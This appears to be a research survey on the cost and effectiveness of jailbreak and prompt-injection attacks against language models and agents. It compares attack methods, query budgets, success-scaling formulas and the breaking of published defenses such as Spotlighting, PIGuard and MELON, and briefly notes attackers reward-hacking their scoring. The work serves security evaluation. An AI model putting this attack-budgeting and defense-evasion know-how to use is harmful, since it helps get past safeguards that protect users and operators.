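gap = log-odds of attacker's exam score - log-odds of target's exam score
log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × gap - 0.79
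```

Suppose the attacker scores 50% on the exam and the target scores 80%. The gap is 0 - 1.39 = -1.39, and the predicted success rate is 4%. Replacing the attacker with a model that also scores 80% brings the gap to zero and raises the prediction to 31%. Both attackers have the same limit on target calls, but the stronger one probably costs more to run. A comparison based only on target calls would leave out that difference.

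The formula's exact percentages don't carry over to other tests. It gives a 50% success rate only when the attacker is more capable than the target, yet TAP with a 7-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5. One likely reason is that Panfilov and colleagues gave every target an extra safety instruction. Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of defense, and four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their scores.

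Still, the trend suggests that He et al. underestimated what LLM-driven attacks can do on the newest models, where the attacker model was furthest behind the target. A stronger attacker model wouldn't improve CodeAttack or BoN, because they don't use one.

An attacker may be able to use a cheaper judge. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge that gave them feedback. The success rate hardly changed when all 25 attempts counted. A better judge helped only when the attacker had to pick a single prompt.

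These tests also partly fill a gap in the study by He and colleagues, which has no multi-turn attacks. With the same number of queries, the multi-turn attack Crescendo generally did worse than PAIR and TAP, although it did better on some of the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's earlier success to using GPT-4 as the attacker. On this evidence, spreading a request over several turns doesn't make up for a weak attacker model.

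### Budgets of 5 to 40 queries

*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLM-driven attacks at budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls to the target model. One of them was the paper's own method, JSB. It scores each response on several qualities and uses the scores to choose its next strategy. All four attacks used Mixtral, a larger model than Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker. The table shows success rates within ten calls on 100 requests from AdvBench, an older test set.

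| Attack | Average of five open-weight models | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 84.4% | 78% | 66% | 19% |
| TAP | 72.6% | 67% | 62% | 15% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 39% | 22% | 2% |

The attacker model also made a big difference. Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna-13B, an older model, and attacked Qwen2.5-7B again with ten calls per request. TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32%, PAIR's from 57% to 37%, and JSB's from 86% to 78%. TAP did better than PAIR with Mixtral but worse with Vicuna, so the attacker model can change the order of even two closely related attacks.

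Raising JSB's limit from 10 calls to 40 increased its average success rate on the open-weight models, which were easier targets, by only 2.4 points. The same change raised its success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 from 19% to 31%, but each additional success took up to about 200 target calls. TAP reached 25% with 40 calls.

The stopping rule also affects how many calls an attack uses. JSB stops when its own judge gives a response a high enough score. Tan and colleagues varied that threshold on the open-weight models, without the ten-call limit. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased success from 87.8% to 90.6%, but average calls per request rose from 8.9 to 13, or nearly 150 extra calls for each additional success. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 calls with no further gain in success.

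Some of JSB's lead may come from choosing well among its prompts rather than from writing better ones. It submits one prompt per request for final grading, which is when Panfilov and colleagues found that a good judge helps. Tan and colleagues also took the first ten calls from longer runs, which may disadvantage attacks that would use different settings for a ten-call run.

The comparison leaves out templates and repeated sampling, so we can't tell from it whether JSB's extra complexity is justified. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, JSB succeeded on 83% of requests within ten calls. CodeAttack succeeded on 95% within eight calls in tests by He and colleagues, which used different requests and a different judge. A test on Claude Haiku 5.5 would be more useful, because the LLM-driven attacks struggled there and none of these studies tried templates on it.

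### Tokens and dollars

Fang and colleagues ran each of 30 attacks with the settings recommended in its original paper, then plotted success rate against average tokens per request. PAIR and the multi-turn attack GTA had high success rates but used far more tokens than most. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR achieved competitive success rates with far fewer tokens.

AIR is also a multi-turn attack, but it constructs its prompts without searching for better ones. It succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-5.1. So not every low-cost attack is as weak on newer models as CodeAttack and BoN, and a comparison that included different attacks could have been more favorable to low-cost ones.

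The two studies report very different results for gpt-oss-120b. The 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues tested averaged 9% on this model, and half never succeeded. Attacks that present the request as code, a database query or an equation averaged 2%. CodeAttack, which belongs to the same family, scored 83.5% in the HarmBench tests by He and colleagues. A lenient judge can't fully explain the difference, because CodeAttack still scored 76% on JailbreakBench with GPT-4o as the judge, as in Fang and colleagues' tests. CodeAttack's eight attempts per request probably helped, but differences in the requests or the model's settings may also have contributed.

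Martignago and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON on 18 requests to Llama 3.1 8B. GPTFuzzer used 600 calls to the target model per success, and PAPILLON used 1,650. The fees for their attacker models, including PAPILLON's judge, were 3 cents per success for GPTFuzzer and 68 cents for PAPILLON.

GPTFuzzer made fewer rewriting calls than PAPILLON partly because it tried each new template on all 18 requests. It wrote 500 templates in total, one at a time. PAPILLON tailored its prompts to each request and made 9,033 rewriting calls, about 500 per request. An attacker with only one request would therefore save few or no rewriting calls by choosing GPTFuzzer.

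Many of GPTFuzzer's queries may also have been unnecessary, because it ran for all 500 rounds even on requests where it had already succeeded. He et al. stopped it at the first success and allowed at most 100 calls, and it still succeeded on 78.5% of requests to the same model, with about 39 target calls per success. The rate in the smaller study was 83%, but that study had only 18 requests, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

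Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreak-Zero* that their method outperformed other automated attacks at a given compute budget, without using strategies written by experts. It succeeded 99.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5. However, they define harmful content by general policies instead of a fixed list of requests. An attacker that can choose among many requests has an easier task than one that needs the answer to a particular question, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others in this section.

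### Choosing among known jailbreaks

An attacker with a large collection of published jailbreaks has to find out which ones work on the target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds has to learn which one pays best while playing. Each jailbreak corresponds to a slot machine. The program tries one jailbreak on each practice request, checks whether it works, and becomes more likely to choose jailbreaks that have succeeded. It optimizes the choice of prompt but leaves the handcrafted prompts unchanged.

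Shukla and colleagues tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models, using 9,036 practice requests and 1,239 test requests. Trying every jailbreak on every practice request would take about 630,000 target calls per model. A bandit algorithm needs 9,036 because it tries one jailbreak per request. With one try per test request, the best bandit algorithm succeeded 37 percentage points more often than random choice. With five tries, success rates reached 97% on average.

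Those rates partly reflect easy requests, since the models answered 44% of the test requests without any jailbreak. The results for gpt-oss-20b are more informative. A jailbreak that was among the best on most models worked on only 6% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, while the bandit found others that raised success to 49%. An attacker who chose jailbreaks by how well they work on most models would have missed those.

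A simpler method might do almost as well as the bandit. With the same 9,036 calls, an attacker could try all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests and keep the best one. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could make this method pick a weak jailbreak. For one Llama model, they constructed an order in which it picked a jailbreak with a 5% success rate, while the bandit picked one with a 67% success rate. But an attacker can shuffle the requests first. With 129 random trials, the standard error of each jailbreak's success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, so the attacker would be extremely unlikely to mistake a 5% jailbreak for a 67% one.

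The number of practice calls is the same however many requests the attacker has. Spread over the 1,239 test requests, the practice calls add about seven calls to each, nearly as many as it takes to try all of CodeAttack's templates. Over 100,000 requests, they would add less than a tenth of a call to each. When Shukla and colleagues skipped the practice and let the bandits learn on the test requests, the success rate fell substantially. The method therefore suits an attacker with many requests better than one with a few.

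*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines how a tester should choose the next attack from a fixed library when attempts are limited. It counts the resources used to make that choice as well as those used by the attacks.

Training an attack on another model first can reduce the number of calls to the real target. When Shukla and colleagues trained a bandit on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and used it on the 27-billion-parameter version, it succeeded on 87% of requests, two percentage points lower than when it was trained on the larger model itself. Transfer to Grok, a closed service, was much weaker. A bandit trained on the smaller Llama 3.1 succeeded on 21% of requests, and the rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

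## How does success grow with more attempts?

The tests described so far allowed between one and a few hundred tries per request, but a determined attacker could make 10,000. Testing at that scale is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a smaller test.

Take one request and an attack that has the same chance p of success on every try. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 - p)^N, so:

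```
success within N tries = 1 - (1 - p)^N
```

Suppose two models both have a single-try success rate of 10%. On the first, every request has a 10% chance of working on each try, so 20 tries raise the success rate to 88%. On the second, one request in ten always works and the rest never do, so the success rate stays at 10% no matter how many tries are made. Testing each request only once would not reveal this difference.

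Real defenses can differ in a similar way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 tries at each of 100 requests to Gemma 2 9B. One defense stopped 99.8% of the tries, so about 20 succeeded, spread over 12 requests. Another stopped 95.6%, so about 440 succeeded, but on only 10 requests.

Most test sets fall between the two extremes, with a different p for each request. The overall failure rate after N tries is then the average of (1 - p)^N over all requests.

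### Where the power law comes from

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced BoN in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times and checked the apparent successes by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 tries per request and 78% after 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on 50% of requests, which is about 11 cents per success.

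On most models, the results roughly followed a power law:

```
-log(ASR@N) = a × N^(-b)
```

When the success rate is close to 100%, -log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, so under the law each doubling of N divides the failure rate by the same factor.

This is much slower than the formula for a single request predicts. With p = 0.1, every 20 extra tries divide the failure rate by about eight, whether they are the first 20 or the tenth 20. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the BoN data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that the failure rate on each request falls exponentially. The average across requests falls more slowly because of the hardest ones.

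If p is a request's chance of success on each try, then after N tries most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/N have not. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the share with p below x shrinks in proportion to x^α as x approaches zero, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to N^(-α). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears if and only if p has this kind of distribution near zero. Their result explains why Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law in the original experiments. Every request to it succeeded within the allowed tries, so it had no tail of very hard requests.

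Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the law by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 - p)^N over the distribution gives:

```
failure rate = ∫ (1-p)^N × p^(α-1) × (1-p)^(β-1) / B(α, β) dp
             = B(α, β+N) / B(α, β)
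             = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]
             ≈ C × N^(-α),   where C = Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)
```

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The second line follows because multiplying by (1-p)^N only adds N to β. For large N, the last ratio of gamma functions is approximately N^(-α).

### What the next dollar buys

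The exponent α determines how much an attacker gains by continuing. Doubling the number of tries multiplies the failure rate by 2^(-α). In the fits that passed a statistical check, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so a doubling would remove anywhere from 10% to 63% of the remaining failures. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula gives the opposite.)

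A request that has already failed N times is probably hard. Under the Beta distribution, its chance of success on the next try is α / (α + β + N), so for large N the next success takes about N/α target calls.

Suppose α is 0.5, the failure rate after N tries is 1/√N, and each call costs one cent. A dollar buys 100 more tries on one request that has not yet succeeded:

| Tries so far | Requests still failing | Average calls per request | Cost of the next success | Chance that the next dollar succeeds |
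|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20 | $2 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 63 | $20 | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 200 | $200 | 0.5% |

The average number of calls stays low because the attacker stops after each success. It also hides how expensive the last successes are.

An attack can have a high single-try success rate but a low α. Feng and colleagues compared BoN with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, on GPT-4.1 mini. Their fitted values imply single-try success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM (α = 0.16) and 15% for BoN (α = 0.37). By the 15th try, BoN was ahead, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

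### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Extrapolating by estimating p for each request and putting it into the formula for N tries underestimates the risk. For example, a request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries. The estimate of p would then be zero, which predicts that the request never succeeds, even though it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

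Hughes and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the power law on logarithmic axes. Using 1,000 tries, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 (7,200 for images and audio) with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low where the final rate was high. The method can fail with less data. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that fitted lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The points used to fit such a line aren't independent, because they all come from the same tries, and the power law may not yet hold at small N.

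SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, fits the Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each request. A request with no successes then counts as evidence that p is low, without forcing it to zero. The best version starts from the success rate measured after n tries and uses only α to extend it:

```
predicted ASR@N = 1 - (1 - ASR@n) × (n/N)^α
```

If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.5, the predicted failure rate after 1,000 tries is 40% × √0.1, or 12.6%. The predicted success rate is about 87%.

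Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, using 159 HarmBench requests. They ran 10,000 tries per request to measure how the success rate actually grew, then gave SABER only 100 tries per request. Its predictions for 1,000 tries had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was six points, and most of the remaining errors were underestimates. The Beta distribution passed the statistical check in 9 of the 12 cases.

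The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For BoN on Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted from 200 tries that reaching 95% would take 466, and the true number was 484. When α is small, slight changes in it can change the estimate a lot. ADV-LLM has a 75% success rate on GPT-4.1 mini, and reaching 95% would take about 22 million tries if α is 0.16, but only 7 million if α is 0.18.

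A tester with a limited number of calls can often learn more by testing more requests than by trying each request more times. In a simulation with 10,000 calls, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 tries on each of 1,000 requests. Kazdan and colleagues suggest using more of the calls on the hardest requests, since these determine the success rate at large N.

### From polynomial to exponential growth

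Halder and colleagues argue that an adversarial prompt can change the form of the curve. They call such prompts injections, although these are jailbreaks. Let p_min be the lowest chance of success that any request can have. If requests thin out as a power law near that minimum, then for large N:

```
failure rate ≈ C × N^(-ν) × e^(-μN),   where μ = -ln(1 - p_min)
```

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, p_min and μ are zero, and only the power law remains. If the prompt gives every request some minimum chance of success, the exponential term eventually dominates. With ν = 0.5 and p_min = 1%, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts divides the power-law term by about 3 and the exponential term by about 8,500.

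Halder and colleagues sampled responses from several Llama and OLMo models, with and without prompts made by GCG and AutoDAN. Without these prompts, failures fell with more attempts at close to a power-law rate. With them, failures could fall much faster, as they did on Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed the power law. They also built a simplified mathematical model in which possible responses form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the adversarial prompt shifts probability toward the unsafe ones. In this mathematical model, some requests stay almost perfectly safe only if the shift is weak.

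If this is right, an expensive search could save more than it costs on the hardest requests. Suppose a search raises p from 0.01% to 1% on one request, cutting the expected number of tries from 10,000 to 100. On a closed service at one cent per call, that saves the attacker $99. A full GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter surrogate costs only about $1, so the search is worthwhile if the suffix transfers. On a downloaded model of that size, the search would not be worthwhile, because it takes as much compute as about 31,000 ordinary tries and saves only 9,900.

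*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this account of exponential growth. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose with N, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at some point between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer. When the exponent rises with N, a fixed exponent predicts too few successes at large N, which fits the underestimates that Hughes et al. and Feng et al. reported.

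Biroli fitted this model to results from up to 100 prompt variants and predicted the failure rate on two Qwen models after 10,000 variants. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. But the fit used 300 responses to each variant, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as the attack it predicted. The result therefore supports the shape of the curve more than it offers a way to test models with fewer responses. Most of the experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights, but a check with ordinary character changes gave a similar pattern.

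Biroli attributes the exponential growth to the limited number of test requests. After enough attempts, the hardest request in any finite set is almost the only one still failing, so the average follows that request's exponential curve. When Biroli used larger sets of requests, the exponential growth began later.

Biroli did not test prompts made by GCG or AutoDAN, so the dispute remains open. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiments with many more requests would show whether the exponential growth they found also moves to larger N. An attacker with a fixed list of requests would benefit from the faster growth under either explanation.

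### More tries or longer prompts?

An attacker can also spend tokens on raising p. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, found that adding long stretches of harmless text to a request made several models more likely to comply. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8%. They then calculated how best to spend a fixed budget of B tokens. If the request has P tokens and the added text has L, the number of tries is:

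```
N = B / (P + L)
```

With P set at 100, a budget of 10,000 tokens allows 100 short attempts, but the best choice was to add about 1,000 tokens to each attempt and make only nine. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was to add about 10,000 tokens to each attempt and make five instead of 500.

When p, the chance that one try succeeds, is small, N tries succeed with probability close to Np. A longer prompt is then worthwhile if it raises p by a larger factor than it raises the prompt's length. Adding 1,000 tokens makes the prompt 11 times as long, but the average success rate never rose by a factor near 11. The gain must therefore come from requests on which the short prompt almost never works.

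The calculation is also least accurate for those requests. Shah and colleagues estimated p from 100 runs per request and put it directly into the formula for N tries, so they treated a request with no successes in those runs as impossible. This understates the success of 500 short tries much more than that of five long ones.

However, their token count favors short prompts because it leaves out the responses. If each response took 250 tokens, 10,000 tokens would cover about 29 short tries or seven long ones, a much smaller gap. The count also leaves out the effort of writing the added text, which an attacker can spread over many tries.

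Hughes and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they combined BoN with many-shot jailbreaking. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combination reduced the tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. It saves tokens only if each try uses less than about 22 times as many tokens as a try with BoN alone.

### Where extrapolation fails

All of these formulas assume that p stays the same across tries. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks, which use earlier responses to write the next prompt. A red-teamer might fail 100 times, work out why, and then succeed on every request. No curve fitted to the first 100 tries could predict that change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which forecasts how risk grows as a model receives more queries, also warns that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

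Gains from adaptive attacks can also level off quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at its first step, and few came after the third. Independent attempts would also succeed mostly at the start if requests varied widely in difficulty, so this pattern alone doesn't show how much TAP benefited from using the results of failed attempts.

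The attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0, so the 100 attempts were effectively one. They recommend checking how many distinct responses each request produces.

Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts, which can make success appear to grow more than it does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model assessed the answers. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. The paper recommends reporting failure rates at several budgets.

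Some requests may have p = 0, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to this case, in which the success rate levels off below 100%. A small test can't easily identify such requests. After 100 failures, p could be zero, but it could also be 1%, in which case at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

Closed services impose limits that the formulas leave out, such as rate limits. If a service allowed 50 tries per request per day, the 484 tries that BoN needed on Llama 3.1 8B would take almost ten days.

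Account bans can stop the attack altogether. If each failed try leads to a ban with probability b, and the attacker can't get another account, then:

```
success before a ban = p / (p + (1 - p) × b)
```

With b = 1%, an attack with p = 10% still succeeds 92% of the time, but one with p = 0.1% succeeds only 9% of the time. Bans therefore work best against the hardest requests, which would otherwise succeed after many tries. If the attacker can buy a new account for $5, each failed try costs an extra five cents on average, which makes the attack about six times as expensive at one cent per call.

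A patch changes p. If it divides every small p by ten, 1,000 tries will succeed only as often as 100 did before. In the example with α = 0.5, the failure rate after 1,000 tries would rise from 3.2% to 10%. A patch that blocks some requests completely would make the curve level off, and finding where would require new tests on the patched model.

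## What do prompt injection tests show?

Unlike a jailbreaker, someone who plants an instruction in an email or on a web page may get only one try against a particular victim, but can practice first. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that many commercial agents (language models that use tools for tasks such as reading mail and running code) are open source. An attacker can run a copy, plant text in it and watch each step the agent takes. Most published query counts for prompt injection measure these practice attempts, not the number of emails that reach a victim.

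A prompt injection's success is easier to check than a jailbreak's, because the attacker usually wants an action instead of an answer. AgentDojo, a widely used test, has 97 user tasks in four settings: office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack. Each task comes with planted instructions, such as sending an email to a stranger, and a program checks whether the agent followed them. This avoids most of the judge errors that inflate jailbreak results.

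A yes-or-no result makes searching harder, though, because when every attempt fails, it doesn't show which came closest. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) explains that jailbreak optimizers can push a model toward a compliant opening, but a more compliant model doesn't necessarily call the right tool with the right details. Optimized injection attacks therefore often use a second model to rate the failures, which adds to their cost.

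A "query" in these tests is normally one complete run of the agent, which can include several model responses. Ten queries to an agent may therefore use much more compute than ten calls to the target model in a jailbreak test.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table shows results for the automated attacks. For defenses that can protect several models, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON's, which is for Llama 3.3 70B.

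| How the defense works | Defense | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning / gradient | 98% / 96% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, Model Armor | Search | 90% |
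| | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | Search | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |

The gradient-based attack was ordinary GCG. In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model made five attempts per session and received the target's response and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions per sample, so one pass took 160 queries per sample. The paper doesn't report how many passes each attack needed, so the total number of queries is unknown.

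In each round of the evolutionary search, the attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a selection of earlier attempts and wrote eight new ones, and a critic model rated every result from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries, or 100 rounds. This counts only queries to the target, each of which also used one call to the attacker and one to the critic.

The fourth kind of attacker was people, who competed in a contest against the eight defenses tested on AgentDojo. Only search and human attacks were tested against the same injection defenses. GCG was tested only against RPO, a jailbreak defense, and reinforcement learning was never run on AgentDojo. The experiments were meant to show that all these defenses can be broken, and they do, but they don't rank the four kinds of attack.

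The attacks were also adaptive. The reinforcement learning attacker read the methods section of each defense's paper, and the search received the filters' confidence scores. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defense works and 95% of the time with a full description. A real attacker may have to discover these details, and the query counts don't include that effort either.

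Automated attackers also exploit flaws in the scoring, a problem called reward hacking. In the test of StruQ, the attacker had to make the model output a target term and could choose the term itself. It repeated a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed only that language models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues say that they checked all their attacks by hand for this sort of error. A trustworthy automated test requires this labor, although an attacker who cares only about real effects may not need it.

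The tests did not include defenses in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. With such a defense, planted text could not have changed the plan in most of the chosen scenarios, so the attack would have failed at any budget. These defenses suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read a message before it knows what to do.

### One template against up to 800 queries

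On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues compared the search with a single fixed template, the benchmark's standard "important instructions" attack. They used 80 scenarios and combined four models with seven defenses or no defense. The median includes only successful searches.

| Target | Template | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
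| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The search makes eight attempts per round, so a median of 13 attempts means that it usually broke Gemini 2.5 Pro by the second round. The template still needs fewer queries per success on that model (3.3), but it fails in 70% of the scenarios and is useless against GPT-5 Mini.

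PIGuard resisted the search best, at a high price. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary user tasks, down from 74%.

Most searches leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the limit of 800 was wasteful. If every failed search on GPT-5 Mini used all 800 queries, the failures alone would add 267 queries per success (0.25 × 800 / 0.75). A limit of 200 would reduce that to 67 and probably lose few successes. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would be more useful in several parallel searches than in one longer search.

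Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report similar query counts in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. Their attack randomly changes part of a suffix, asks the target model which version is more likely to work, and keeps that one. Across jailbreaks, injections and altered images, it needed 5 to 450 queries on average. They give separate counts only for jailbreaks, which averaged from 5 queries on GPT-4.1 mini to 79 on Claude Sonnet 4, with a limit of 200.

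The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 seems to leave out failures too. The attack failed on 60% of requests, so if each failure used 200 queries, the average over all requests would be at least 120. Counting those failures gives about 152 queries per request and 379 per success, nearly five times the published number. To use the method for injections, the attacker must also practice by querying the model directly, which is rarely possible through a stranger's email assistant.

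### People against the search

More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 over 40 challenges. Contestants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, wrote a text to plant, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the planted text, and whoever wrote the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200.

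The search and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people succeeded on fewer than the search.

The perfect score is the combined result of many people. If 100 people try a scenario and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. Nasr and colleagues describe people as more query-efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but a fair count would include everyone's queries. If 200 people had made 50 queries each on one scenario, the total would have been 10,000.

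The search, by contrast, had one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs. If a new run had a one-in-three chance of success on each of the nine scenarios where the search failed, three more runs on each would solve about six of them on average. That would bring the total to 26 of 29 and put the search ahead of the best individual. The three runs would together use at most 2,400 more queries on each of the nine scenarios.

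The contest may also understate what people can do. Contestants chose where to spend their effort, so the three who tried every scenario may have failed at some because they got bored or saw a better prize elsewhere. The search, by contrast, worked through every scenario with the same limit.

The prize fund also doesn't measure what the contestants' time would have cost at a normal wage. It averages $500 per challenge, but the prizes were for results rather than hours worked, and most contestants presumably earned nothing.

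The contest's success rates per submission also can't be compared with the search's medians. They varied widely. Without a defense, for example, the rate was 0.2% on GPT-5 Mini in one office challenge and 29% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a Slack challenge. The rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher, at 44%, when Spotlighting was added in the Slack challenge, though the defense is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The scoring encouraged people to resubmit shorter versions of a text that already worked, so these rates reflect both finding a working attack and refining it.

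One table is also hard to reconcile with the claim that contestants defeated every challenge. It lists a success rate of 0.0% against GPT-5 in the travel challenge, with and without a filter. Either successes were rarer than one in 2,000 submissions, or a challenge counted as defeated when an attack succeeded against any of its models.

Larger contests show similarly low success rates per attempt. In the public competition that Zou, Lin and colleagues described in July 2025, people sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents, and just over 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. The organizers then reran a selection of strong attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries.

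### Templates, search and training on one budget

Three studies from 2026 come closer to comparing attacks at equal cost. Chen and colleagues gave their attack, AutoInject, up to 260 queries for each pair of a user task and a planted instruction. AutoInject trains a new small attacker model (1.5 billion parameters) on each pair and uses GPT-4o mini to judge whether a new attempt looks more promising than the best one so far. Their baselines included six handwritten templates from AgentDojo, each tried once.

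The study doesn't report the share of pairs that at least one of the six templates would break. This share is the success rate of an attacker who tries all six, and it can't exceed the sum of the templates' separate success rates.

| Model | Best template | All six templates | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | at most 45.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | at most 66.5% | 48.0% |
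| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | at most 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7% | at most 11.3% | 12.6% |

On three of the four models, AutoInject breaks some pairs that none of the templates break. On GPT-4.1 nano, six queries might work better than 260.

The templates need far fewer queries per success than AutoInject in every case. AutoInject uses all 260 queries whenever it fails, so each success takes at least 188 queries on Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 2,000 on GPT-5 nano. The best template takes about 4 queries per success on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 63 on GPT-5 nano. Both attacks need roughly ten times as many queries or more on GPT-5 nano, the newer model.

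A weak attacker model may be limiting AutoInject's success rate. AutoInject used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write its attacks and reached 22% on MetaSecAlign 70B. The evolutionary search run by Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 96% on the same target, with a median of 37 queries. The two tests also used different scenarios.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that also count the queries used in training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker model with 15,000 queries on 100 examples, then tested it on 1,700 cases from 13 sets of reading and summarizing tasks. The target was the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's totals and average success rates, with PISmith's training queries spread over the 1,700 cases.

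| Attack | Success rate | Queries per case | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template combining several tricks | 7% | 1 | 14 |
| PAIR | 16% | 44 | 274 |
| TAP | 11% | 48 | 439 |
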